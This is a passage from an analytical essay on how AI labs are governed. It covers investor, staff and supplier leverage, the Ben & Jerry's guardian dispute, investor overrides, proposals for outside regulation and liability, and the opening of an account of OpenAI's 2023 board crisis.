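Pressure does the most damage when the product is worth releasing even without the feature, because the controller then has a good reason to give in. Labs generally believe their models are worth releasing even then. A controller who refused every risk would be immune to the threat, but Weiss thinks such a person would harm society by blocking useful products. He concludes that anyone assessing a lab's structure should ask which of its stakeholders is most indispensable.

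The example assumes that the investor would really let the company fail and that nobody else would fund it. Both assumptions suit a small start-up better than a leading lab. An investor that lets a lab fail loses whatever it has already put in. *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), an account of recent deals by the law firm Goodwin, reports that founders have the advantage in the most sought-after AI financings. Some investors have accepted that they can veto a sale of the company only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of their money.

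Investors' leverage depends on how much a lab needs their money. Anthropic had enough cash before its listing that it could probably have survived one investor's refusal to fund it. OpenAI has fallen short of its own projections and has yet to list, so investors' opinions matter more to it. Its nonprofit can appoint and remove every director, but that power doesn't make investors more willing to buy shares.

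Compute partners have further reasons to want speed. Weiss writes that large technology companies often invest to get early access to a start-up's technology or to sell more cloud computing. A cap on investors' returns, like the one OpenAI once had, does little to weaken these motives. Weiss thinks a cap could even discourage caution, because investors who cannot share in large future gains have less reason to give up money now for a safer product.

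Google and Broadcom both supply Anthropic with computing technology and own shares in it, which makes them superstakeholders. Anthropic is somewhat protected because it buys capacity from three large cloud companies. In Hart and Moore's example, the skipper gets nothing when the tycoon owns the yacht, because the tycoon and the chef can easily find another skipper. A lab that can switch suppliers has a similar advantage over each of them, but only if another supplier has spare chips of the right kind.

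### Paying people differently

If holding shares makes staff and suppliers a threat to the mission, a lab could try paying them another way. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers safety-linked pay and special kinds of debt as remedies.

A lab could link pay to safety through performance share units, which large companies often grant and which typically deliver more or fewer shares after three years depending on results. Staff would receive more shares if the lab met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But nobody has a good measure of AI safety, and whoever chose the measure would control a large part of everyone's pay. A board that had drifted from the mission could choose a measure that was easy to meet, so the chapter suggests that an outside referee, such as Anthropic's Trust, would be better. Three years is too short for harms that appear later, but recruits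 would dislike waiting longer for their shares. Linking pay to accidents would also give staff a reason to hide them.

The lab could issue special debt to raise cash for paying people who don't share its mission. It would not have to repay a corporate social responsibility bond if it met its social goals. Flexible low-yield paper pays little interest but converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Either would make drifting from the mission expensive for existing shareholders, since the lab would have to repay the bond or give the lenders part of the company. Somebody would again have to decide whether the lab had kept to its mission. The chapter's main objection is that too few investors would accept such terms. Anthropic can now sell securities to the public, which should widen the market, but charitably minded buyers are unlikely to cover much of its computing bill.

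Paying everyone in cash instead of shares would be simpler. The chapter notes that start-ups generally earn too little to do this, though Anthropic now takes in billions of dollars a month. But a rival can offer shares that might triple in value, so a lab that pays only in cash must match what employees think those shares are worth. Employees would also still hold the shares they already have. Anthropic's listing may help more, since employees who sell their shares on the market have less to lose from a delay, though they also have less reason to stay.

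### When staff want restraint

Staff have sometimes used their power to stop a company doing something profitable. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and that year it adopted a rule against building AI for weapons. Google was an ordinary listed company with no trust or nonprofit to protect its mission, yet its staff achieved the kind of restraint that supporters of those structures hope for. But the contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue, and Google dropped the weapons rule in 2025.

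Delaying a frontier model would cost staff much more, and those who worry most about AI have tended to leave instead of bargaining. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought their safety work was real but inadequate under the pressure they faced. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

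Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He still stayed at the company. Stanciuc thinks both men were caught in the same trap, in which nobody believes that one lab can safely stop alone. Worried employees may not restrain their own lab if they think that delaying it would only help a less careful one.

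David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. In his October 8 piece *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to quit.

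These departures drew attention to the risks, but neither resignation is known to have delayed a model. OpenAI's staff had more influence in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave and said what would make them stay, whereas a researcher who has already left has no more work to withhold. If only the most cautious people follow Bengio's advice, the remaining staff will be keener on speed, and the next board that wants a delay will have fewer allies inside the lab. If enough staff leave, the lab may have to slow down because it cannot do the work. Some people who leave also add to the race. Fried and Reiter note that several of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start companies that could compete with it.

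### If AI does more of the research

Staff power depends on labs needing staff, and AI now writes much of the labs' code. Rajan (2012), in *The Corporation in Finance*, offers a theory of what could happen next. He argues that a new firm starts with a few irreplaceable people, which makes outsiders reluctant to finance it. To repay investors, the founder must later standardize the work so that others could do it, and control then moves towards the investors. Rajan describes how Henry Ford insisted on parts precise enough to be interchangeable, so that moderately skilled workers could run his assembly line without craftsmen to rework badly finished parts.

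Automated research could do the same to a lab's engineers. In the bargaining example, suppose AI raises the value of the lab's assets without the staff from 10 to 50, and rivals need researchers less, so the staff's outside option falls from 70 to 20. The owner's share then rises from 20 to (100 + 50 − 20) / 2 = 65.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has begun to automate labs' research work but has not gone far. In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). The lab had seen no significant speed-up in its overall progress. In an interview published in late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, 2026,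 *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Neither account shows how easily a lab could replace the people who still steer the work. For a while, automation may give a few senior researchers more power, because each of their decisions would direct far more work.

If automating AI research does eventually weaken the staff, the guardians will not necessarily gain all the power that the staff lose. AI systems that do research run on chips, and labs rent many of their chips from compute partners. A board that controlled the model's weights would have less to fear from a mass resignation, but it would depend even more on the companies that own the data centres. It would also have fewer employees who could refuse to launch a dangerous model.

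## The case that mission guardians can do harm

Fried and Reiter worry more that mission guardians will do too much than that they will do too little. In their view, people who answer to nobody can hurt a company's investors and set back the mission they are there to protect. They also agree with critics that guardians may fail to resist staff, suppliers and investors.

Investors can replace ordinary directors, and a company can pay them in shares so that they gain when it does well. But investors cannot remove guardians, and nobody can design a bonus for benefiting humanity, because the goal is too open-ended to measure. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals". A guardian may still be wise and conscientious, but the structure provides no way to correct one who isn't.

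Guardians exist partly to sacrifice profit, so Fried and Reiter count harm to investors as a failure only when the guardians also achieve the opposite of what they think the mission requires. They call this combination "double trouble". They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission could clash sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They find double trouble at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023, when directors dismissed Sam Altman and most of those directors soon lost their seats.

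### How Unilever and the guardians shared power

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used the ice cream business to promote progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it. To win the deal, Unilever accepted an independent 11-seat board to which it appointed only two directors. The other nine directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

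Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who ran the staff. The independent board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and it oversaw charitable giving. It could also block any use of the trademark that a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. The board could therefore claim a say in who sold the ice cream, even though it had no authority over budgets or employees.

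For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. According to its later court complaint, the board objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the plant open. If that account is right, the guardians did restrain the company. Fried and Reiter report the episode but still call the whole experiment a "spectacular failure".

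### The decision on Israel

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and his territory included land beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2020, Ben & Jerry's independent board, which Anuradha Mittal had chaired for two years, told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. An amended licence that October covered only "the State of Israel", but Zinger kept selling in the settlements. Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location.

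On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive had a sentence added that promised the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position.

The backlash fell mainly on Unilever. More than 30 American states had laws against boycotts of Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued in the United States, and other plaintiffs filed two class actions in Israel. Some shareholders also sued Unilever, accusing it of misleading them about the risks, but a court later dismissed the suit. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund had been buying Unilever's shares, advised the chief executive to end the boycott and joined Unilever's board in July 2022.

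Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022. It gave him everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, including the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. The independent board sued in July and settled in December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups and, after a 2023 amendment, $2 million a year for at least ten years to benefit Palestinian almond farmers. By November 2024 the two sides were in court again, over donations Unilever had refused to approve and statements it had allegedly blocked.

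In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which made Mittal and two other guardians ineligible. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Unilever kept just under 20% of Magnum (Inklebarger 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*), so Fried and Reiter slightly overstate the effect of the spin-off when they think it permanently shields Unilever's investors from the guardians.

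### How much the decision cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever's share price fell sharply around the time of the announcement, wiping out almost $10 billion. They cite a news report of a fall of as much as 6% and a prior market value of about $150 billion, which would put the loss at no more than about $9 billion. They also write that Unilever's losses during the dispute far exceeded the value of Ben & Jerry's.

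The shares fell on July 22, three days after the announcement, when Unilever published its half-year results. *Inflation worries overshadow Unilever's strong first half, hit shares* (Cavale, 2021) put the fall at 6.2%, or $9.65 billion, and attributed it to a warning about commodity costs. *Unilever is adding a new ingredient to its ice cream* (Mellor, 2021) gave the same explanation. Even the article that Fried and Reiter cite, Business Insider's *Unilever dips 6% as rising commodity prices cut into margin outlook* (2021), mentioned the boycott only as background.

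Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Unilever released disappointing results at about the same time, but they do not try to separate the two causes. An event study could have done so by comparing the share price just after the announcement with the price predicted from the wider market's movements. The best-documented divestment, by New York's pension fund, was small. The fund held $111 million of Unilever's shares, less than 0.1% of the company's value.

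They also note that Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022. The Reuters headline they cite mentions the "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy a consumer-health business, in which the guardians had no part. The Israel decision did cause harm, through lawsuits and the hostility of state governments, but the $10 billion figure is not a usable estimate of it.

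### Whether the guardians defeated their own mission

The claim that the guardians achieved the opposite of their aim overstates the harm they did. Zinger had been selling the ice cream for more than 30 years and would probably have continued under renewed licences if the guardians had done nothing. Their decision did set back people who wanted the sales to end, because a later board might have refused to renew Zinger's licence, but no board can stop Zinger as an owner.

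The guardians also gained something, since Zinger did not receive the English trademarks and the settlement included a promise of at least $20 million over ten years to benefit Palestinian farmers. Fried and Reiter describe this as using "hold-up power to extract funds for favored recipients", but a director who thought the mission included Palestinian rights would call it progress. Fried and Reiter concede that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. Some of the money may not have arrived, as the guardians accuse Unilever of missing payments of $2.5 million and $2 million, according to *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026).

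It is also unclear whether the mission covered the issue. Fried and Reiter think it did not, because the company's listed priorities concerned matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in dairy farming, and its articles called the mission "nonpartisan". But the same articles included a commitment to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities". This supports the guardians' defence, but also the more general worry that people who choose their own successors can read a great deal into such a vague mission.

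The guardians have fared badly since the paper appeared. In August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of their lawsuit. Stempel reports that Castel found the merger agreement gave them no right to sue on the company's behalf, though they may still challenge the new rules on who can serve on the board. Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The old guardians have lost control of the board meant to protect the mission, which fits the warning that their actions could backfire.

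These events also weaken the claim that the guardians were "fully insulated", meaning that investors could not remove them. An owner that can empty the board by changing the bylaws has considerable power over it. Fried and Reiter anticipate this objection, answering that the legality of the change is disputed and that for more than four years everyone involved behaved as if the directors were unaccountable. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's, arguing that a subsidiary with a social purpose is dangerously exposed to a parent that doesn't share it. On that reading, the guardians needed more protection, starting with the right to sue.

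The people involved still disagree about who wrecked the arrangement. Both founders have backed the guardians, and Greenfield resigned in protest in September 2025. Magnum alleges that Mittal created a toxic culture and steered about $350,000 from the company's foundation to a nonprofit she founded, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Her lawyer calls this a campaign of intimidation, and she is suing for defamation. In its *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), the Ben & Jerry's Foundation accuses Unilever of threatening the directors for more than a year.

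Fried discloses on the paper's first page that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the conflicts the paper discusses. He doesn't say which side hired him. Readers can check the court filings that he and Reiter cite, and his involvement gives them more reason than usual to check how the two characterize events.

### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

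The chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk both have outside investors and a controlling body whose members choose their own successors, yet neither has had a comparable crisis. Fried and Reiter do not count them as counterexamples, because their controlling bodies want much the same thing as the investors.

The Hershey Trust holds about 80% of Hershey's votes and uses its income from the company to support a school. Its trustees must keep that money coming, and would breach their duty by appointing directors who sacrificed profit for other goals. The Novo Nordisk Foundation aims to give Novo Nordisk a stable basis for its business and research, and to fund medical research, diabetes care in hospitals and other scientific and humanitarian work. It achieves the first aim by keeping control of the company, and it needs the company's profits for the others. A foundation whose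 mission is to make AI benefit humanity might instead have to stop a very profitable product.

This distinction is reasonable, but it leaves only two companies with fully insulated guardians, and one of them went 21 years without an open conflict. Fried and Reiter accept that such guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely, but doubt that either crisis would have happened under directors accountable to people with money at stake. They may be right, but such directors might also have closed the Waterbury plant. An ordinary board is less likely to pursue a social mission at all, which is partly why it is less likely to damage one by pursuing it clumsily.

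They predict that few companies will choose fully insulated guardians. Of the two companies that have had them, only Ben & Jerry's chose them deliberately. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state regulators limited how far it could change. The prediction will probably come true, but it is a weak test of the theory. Hardly any company chose such guardians before the two crises either, and because guardians cost investors money, investors have reason to avoid them even where they work.

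### From ice cream to AI

A lab's guardians seem less likely to stumble into a fight like the one at Ben & Jerry's. The guardians there took up a political conflict that had little to do with making ice cream, while safety is central to what a lab sells. They also had no control over the staff, so they had to fight the chief executive in public. Guardians who appoint a lab's whole board can ask managers for three more months of testing and reverse that decision when the results arrive, which is much easier than retracting a boycott.

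Mistakes by a lab's guardians could cost investors more, because those guardians may control the entire business, whereas Ben & Jerry's was a small part of Unilever. The possible benefits are also larger, though Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two labs would achieve much while rivals without guardians took the opportunities those labs gave up. A long delay that would look foolish at Ben & Jerry's could be sensible at a lab if it had even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe.

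### What an investor override changes

A company can limit the damage its guardians can do with an investor override, which lets a large majority of shareholders end or change the guardians' powers. Anthropic has one. Its legal advisers call it a failsafe, while Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. Guardians who fear removal are less likely to take steps that most shareholders strongly oppose, whether those steps are reckless or justified but expensive. Fried and Reiter expect any company that installs guardians in future to include an override.

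They think shareholders would seldom use this power when humanity was really in danger, because shareholders would either agree with the guardians or fear public criticism and government intervention. The power should therefore mainly deter guardians who are being unreasonable.

Hart and Zingales's λ, the weight that a shareholder gives to harm done to other people, shows what this depends on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that guardians block a launch that would earn shareholders 10 and do harm D to outsiders. A shareholder wants to keep the block if

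λD > 10.

If D is 2, no shareholder with a λ between 0 and 1 wants to keep the block, and the override corrects a mistake. If D is 50, every shareholder with a λ above 0.2 wants to keep it. If those shareholders hold more than a quarter of the votes, an override that needs three-quarters will fail. But if D is 15, a shareholder needs a λ above about 0.67 to want to keep the block. The block would still do more good than harm, but shareholders would be much more likely to overturn it.

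Shareholders must also agree on how large D is. Suppose the harm would be 500 if it happened. A shareholder with a λ of 0.5 who puts its probability at 10% expects harm of 50 and votes to keep the block. Another with the same λ who puts the probability at 2% expects harm of 10 and votes to remove the guardians. When safety researchers have found model behaviour they cannot explain, either estimate might be reasonable, and shareholders have a financial reason to believe the lower one. Requiring a larger majority would protect guardians from such a vote but make it harder for investors to stop guardians who were wrong.

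## The case that only outside regulation can bind

An investor override lets shareholders overrule the guardians, but the decision stays inside the company. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley once hoped a company could make such decisions well by itself. McCauley joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2018 and Toner in 2021, and both left after Sam Altman's return in November 2023. Six months later, in the Economist essay *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (2024), they explained why they had lost that hope.

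### The argument from OpenAI's board

When Toner and McCauley joined OpenAI's board, they were cautiously optimistic that the company's self-governance could become a blueprint for others. They argue that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. In their view, its nonprofit structure didn't work, and they conclude that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand" the pressure of profit incentives. Because those incentives won't always match the public good, they say, governments must start building effective regulation now. According to *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation*, The Digital Speaker's commentary on their essay, they also accept that many people in the industry sincerely try to develop AI responsibly.

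The premise that OpenAI was the best case is open to doubt. Its board had strong formal powers, but the lab relied on a single compute partner and its staff were about to sell shares. A lab with several suppliers and better-informed directors might do better. Even a structure that can't reliably restrain a lab would still be useful if it prevented four out of five reckless launches.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, rejected their predecessors' account in The Economist within a week. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. They also called Altman "highly forthcoming", as Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors* (2024) reported. They said that OpenAI had held discussions with officials around the world.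 Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, accepts that these discussions took place but doubts that Taylor and Summers replied in good faith.

If the review is right, the crisis was not simply a contest between safety and profit. Toner and McCauley's argument can still hold, because it depends only on the board having had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive but being unable to make the dismissal last. A board acting for safety reasons would have faced the same staff and investors. Discussions with officials do not oblige a company to do anything either.

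Toner has since put more weight on what directors and officials can find out. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she told a Senate subcommittee that launch dates at some companies determine how much safety work gets done. She asked Congress to require disclosure of safety tests and incidents, license outside auditors, protect whistleblowers, hire more technical experts and clarify who is liable for harm. The Daily Journal reported that in May 2026 she testified by video in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley told the same court that directors could not trust the information they received, and that the failure of internal governance was a reason for stronger regulation.

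Poor information is a different problem from the profit motive, and a regulator, being further from the lab, would face it too. Toner's proposals address this problem directly. None of them would by itself stop a lab from launching a model whose behaviour its researchers could not explain, but they would make it much harder to launch one without outsiders knowing. She also wants Congress to prepare stronger oversight for later.

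### Three claims that need separate support

People who favour outside regulation often treat three independent claims as one: that self-governance fails under pressure, that a law removes the disadvantage of being the first lab to restrain itself because it applies to every rival, and that a law has sanctions which staff and investors cannot vote away.

OpenAI's trouble shows that self-governance fails in general only if it came from pressures that other labs share, rather than from OpenAI's particular directors and chief executive. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) gives two more cases. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI cut its testing time before release. These cases are good evidence that voluntary promises weaken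 under competition. They are weaker evidence about boards, since Thomas doesn't report that directors objected in either case and lost. Even if self-governance always failed, governments might fail too.

According to Thomas, no lab would suffer for investing in safety if every lab had to meet the same standard. Such a rule would also have weakened the OpenAI staff's 2023 threat to move to Microsoft, because Microsoft would have had to run the same tests. The rule would work only if it covered every rival that could take a lab's customers and officials enforced it evenly. Even then, it would remove only part of the cost of waiting. If every lab had to test for three more months, Anthropic would lose no sales to a rival's newer model, but its payments to compute suppliers would still fall due. Its investors would have less to fear from the delay but still some reason to lobby against the rule.

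Sanctions deter a lab only if it expects them to cost more than it gains by breaking the rule. If G is the gain, F the fine and p the chance that officials discover and prove the violation, a lab that cares only about money obeys when

p × F > G.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching early is worth $2 billion to a lab and the chance of proving the violation is 25%. The fine must then exceed $8 billion to deter the lab. A regulator with the power to block releases wouldn't need to catch violations afterwards, but it would have to judge each model before anyone knew how the model would behave in use.

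Shareholders can't vote to repeal a statute, but they can lobby the legislators who can. So the claim about sanctions also depends on politicians resisting pressure better than directors do. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, thinks political and financial incentives both favour acceleration. She also cites polling in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in development until safeguards exist. Voters can at least punish legislators, which they can't do to a lab's directors.

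### What regulators know and who tells them

Legislators work slowly, and much of what they need to know about a model is either secret or known to its builders but never written down. Toner concedes that there is no agreed method for measuring a model's risks. Companies often conclude that regulation is premature, and she replies that the same gap hasn't stopped them from building more capable systems. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to wait, but it leaves open which tests a regulator should require.

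Thomas proposes regulating frontier labs much as the United States regulates brokerage firms. Those firms fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for them and can fine or expel them. Every broker must belong to it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve major rules. Minor changes take effect at once, but the agency has 60 days to reverse them. Under Thomas's plan, Congress would make every frontier lab join a similar body, probably the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, and would create a new agency to supervise it. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, the lab would have to pass further tests before releasing it. If the lab released the model without passing them, the body could suspend it.

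This would give the rule-makers much better information, but it would also give the labs more influence. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with a seat on the board. Thomas would add independent directors and wants an agency that is willing to intervene. He also points out that officials can watch a dozen firms more closely than thousands.

Critics think the labs already have too much influence over regulation. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours regulation, says the companies can no longer oppose every rule and so are putting themselves "in the driver's seat". R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* warns that lawmakers without expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate, and end up with safety rules that keep out new competitors. Thomas doubts that such rules would keep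 competitors out, because training a frontier model already costs billions and compliance would add little. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* identifies 27 patterns of corporate influence and applies them to 100 articles. These patterns help people recognize such influence, but they can't show how much any law would have differed without it.

The labs don't all want the same rules, however. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared what five companies have proposed:

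| Company | Proposed arrangement before release | Could officials block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models | Yes, if the risk of catastrophic harm is significant |
| Microsoft (in 2023) | A new regulator licenses models | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| OpenAI | An existing federal centre becomes the main testing body | OpenAI doesn't address this |
| Google | Labs certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Not at their discretion |
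| Meta | Labs share partly trained models and lend technical staff to the government | No, Meta rejects review before release |

A company may ask for a strict rule that it doesn't expect to get, so these proposals are weak evidence of what each company would accept. Companies also change their positions. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor against a patchwork of state rules. By September 2026, it was asking for mandatory national requirements and backing four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to endorse. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, attributes the change to the recent jump in capabilities and acknowledges that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks.

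### Borders

A national law can do little to restrain a lab that neither operates nor sells in the country. In May 2025 Altman told senators that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time" and that keeping it would require regulation that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). Mark Zuckerberg argues that delaying a release by even a month could make the United States lose its lead, as Pielemeier and colleagues report.

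Toner, who has studied Chinese AI, considers this argument weaker than it appears. In 2024 she judged that Chinese developers were far from overtaking American ones, and noted that China already regulated AI. Her estimate of the gap is now two years old, and Lehane expects models from around the world to come increasingly close to today's frontier. But an American law would still cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which are each other's closest competitors, so it could remove much of the disadvantage of going first without any treaty. Removing the rest would take a treaty or shared standards. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman called for global standards at the Council in September 2026.

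### The people who carry out the rules

If a law forbade the release of a model until the lab had tested it for dangerous capabilities, the lab's own researchers would probably run many of the tests and be the first to see behaviour they couldn't explain. Some existing laws depend heavily on these researchers. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that California and New York require labs to publish safety frameworks and follow them, which lets the labs decide much of what the frameworks say.

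In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024), Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, examined how safety warnings moved through OpenAI. A Preparedness Team looked for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to the company's leaders and the board. But the chief executive appointed the group after consulting the board, and its membership rotated every year. The directors therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees to tell them when to overrule him.

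Caputo suggests that labs copy independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The Fed covers its expenses with interest from government securities instead of money from Congress. A lab could protect its safety staff from dismissal, have the board approve their appointments, and pay them from a fund that doesn't depend on growth. He admits this would create friction and could delay useful products.

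In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they acted within the company's working norms and that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. This is their side of a disputed dismissal. If Caputo's protections had covered them, the three might still have lost their jobs, but OpenAI would have had to show cause.

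The independence of a lab's safety team would be less secure than that of an agency such as the Federal Reserve, which is protected by a statute that a president can't repeal alone. The team would depend on a company policy, which the company could change when the team became inconvenient, unless a law prevented it. Caputo himself thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

### Liability and directors

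The law can also influence a board without telling it how to test a model. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) describes how, when people harmed by a product sue the company, shareholders may then sue the directors for failing to oversee the risk. Claims for damages can therefore give directors a financial reason to care about some of the harms that a lab's mission is meant to prevent.

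This changes the earlier example in which guardians block a launch that would earn shareholders 10 and do harm D to outsiders. Suppose the company must compensate victims for a share ℓ of the harm. A shareholder who gives weight λ to the harm that remains wants to keep the block if

ℓD + λ(1 − ℓ)D > 10.

If D is 15 and the company must pay for half the harm, a λ above about 0.33 is enough, which is half the threshold without liability. Liability therefore makes shareholders less likely to override guardians who are right.

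Liability works less well for the largest disasters. Thomas notes that labs will discount a liability they could never pay. If a launch has a 1% chance of causing harm worth 100 times the company's value, the expected harm equals the company's entire value, but shareholders expect to lose only 1% of it. Courts may also struggle to find fault when nobody at the company could have foreseen what a model did. Petrin thinks such gaps are rare for now, since most harm can be traced to failures in design, testing or supervision, but judges have given directors little specific guidance on AI.

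### Whether "only" is justified

Toner and McCauley's experience supports the view that a lab's structure is not enough to restrain it. The stronger claim, that only outside regulation can bind a lab, is harder to defend because regulation itself relies on cooperation inside the lab. Whistleblowers need someone to receive their warnings, auditors need access, and regulators need test results that nobody in the lab has softened. A board with some independence from the chief executive makes all of this easier. A law also helps the board, because directors who order a delay can tell staff that rivals must wait too.

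Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, takes roughly this position in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He joined the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee although he thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He hopes to improve oversight from inside, but says the world should judge labs by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Wildeford adds, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that voluntary practice gives lawmakers evidence that a rule is workable before they impose it. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* expresses less hope about both appointed boards and state bureaucracy, and proposes making corporate governance itself more democratic.

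A lab's internal safeguards can also hinder regulation if politicians treat them as a reason not to legislate. Caputo recalls that OpenAI and others defended self-regulation when they opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier AI, and that the governor vetoed it partly on those grounds. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes it as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, while *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that it lets companies define their own oversight. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or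 impose sanctions. An auditor who found a reason to delay a launch would therefore report it to directors already under pressure from staff, suppliers and investors to go ahead.

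## What the 2023 OpenAI board crisis showed

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors defied the company's staff, its main supplier and its investors. They dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. The first accounts of those five days relied heavily on leaks and social media posts. Better evidence has since come from a review by the law firm WilmerHale, former director Ilya Sutskever's October 2025 deposition, and the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

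### The legal position on November 17

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members that day. Three were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. These three held no equity in the company, according to the announcement OpenAI (2023) published that day. The board owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

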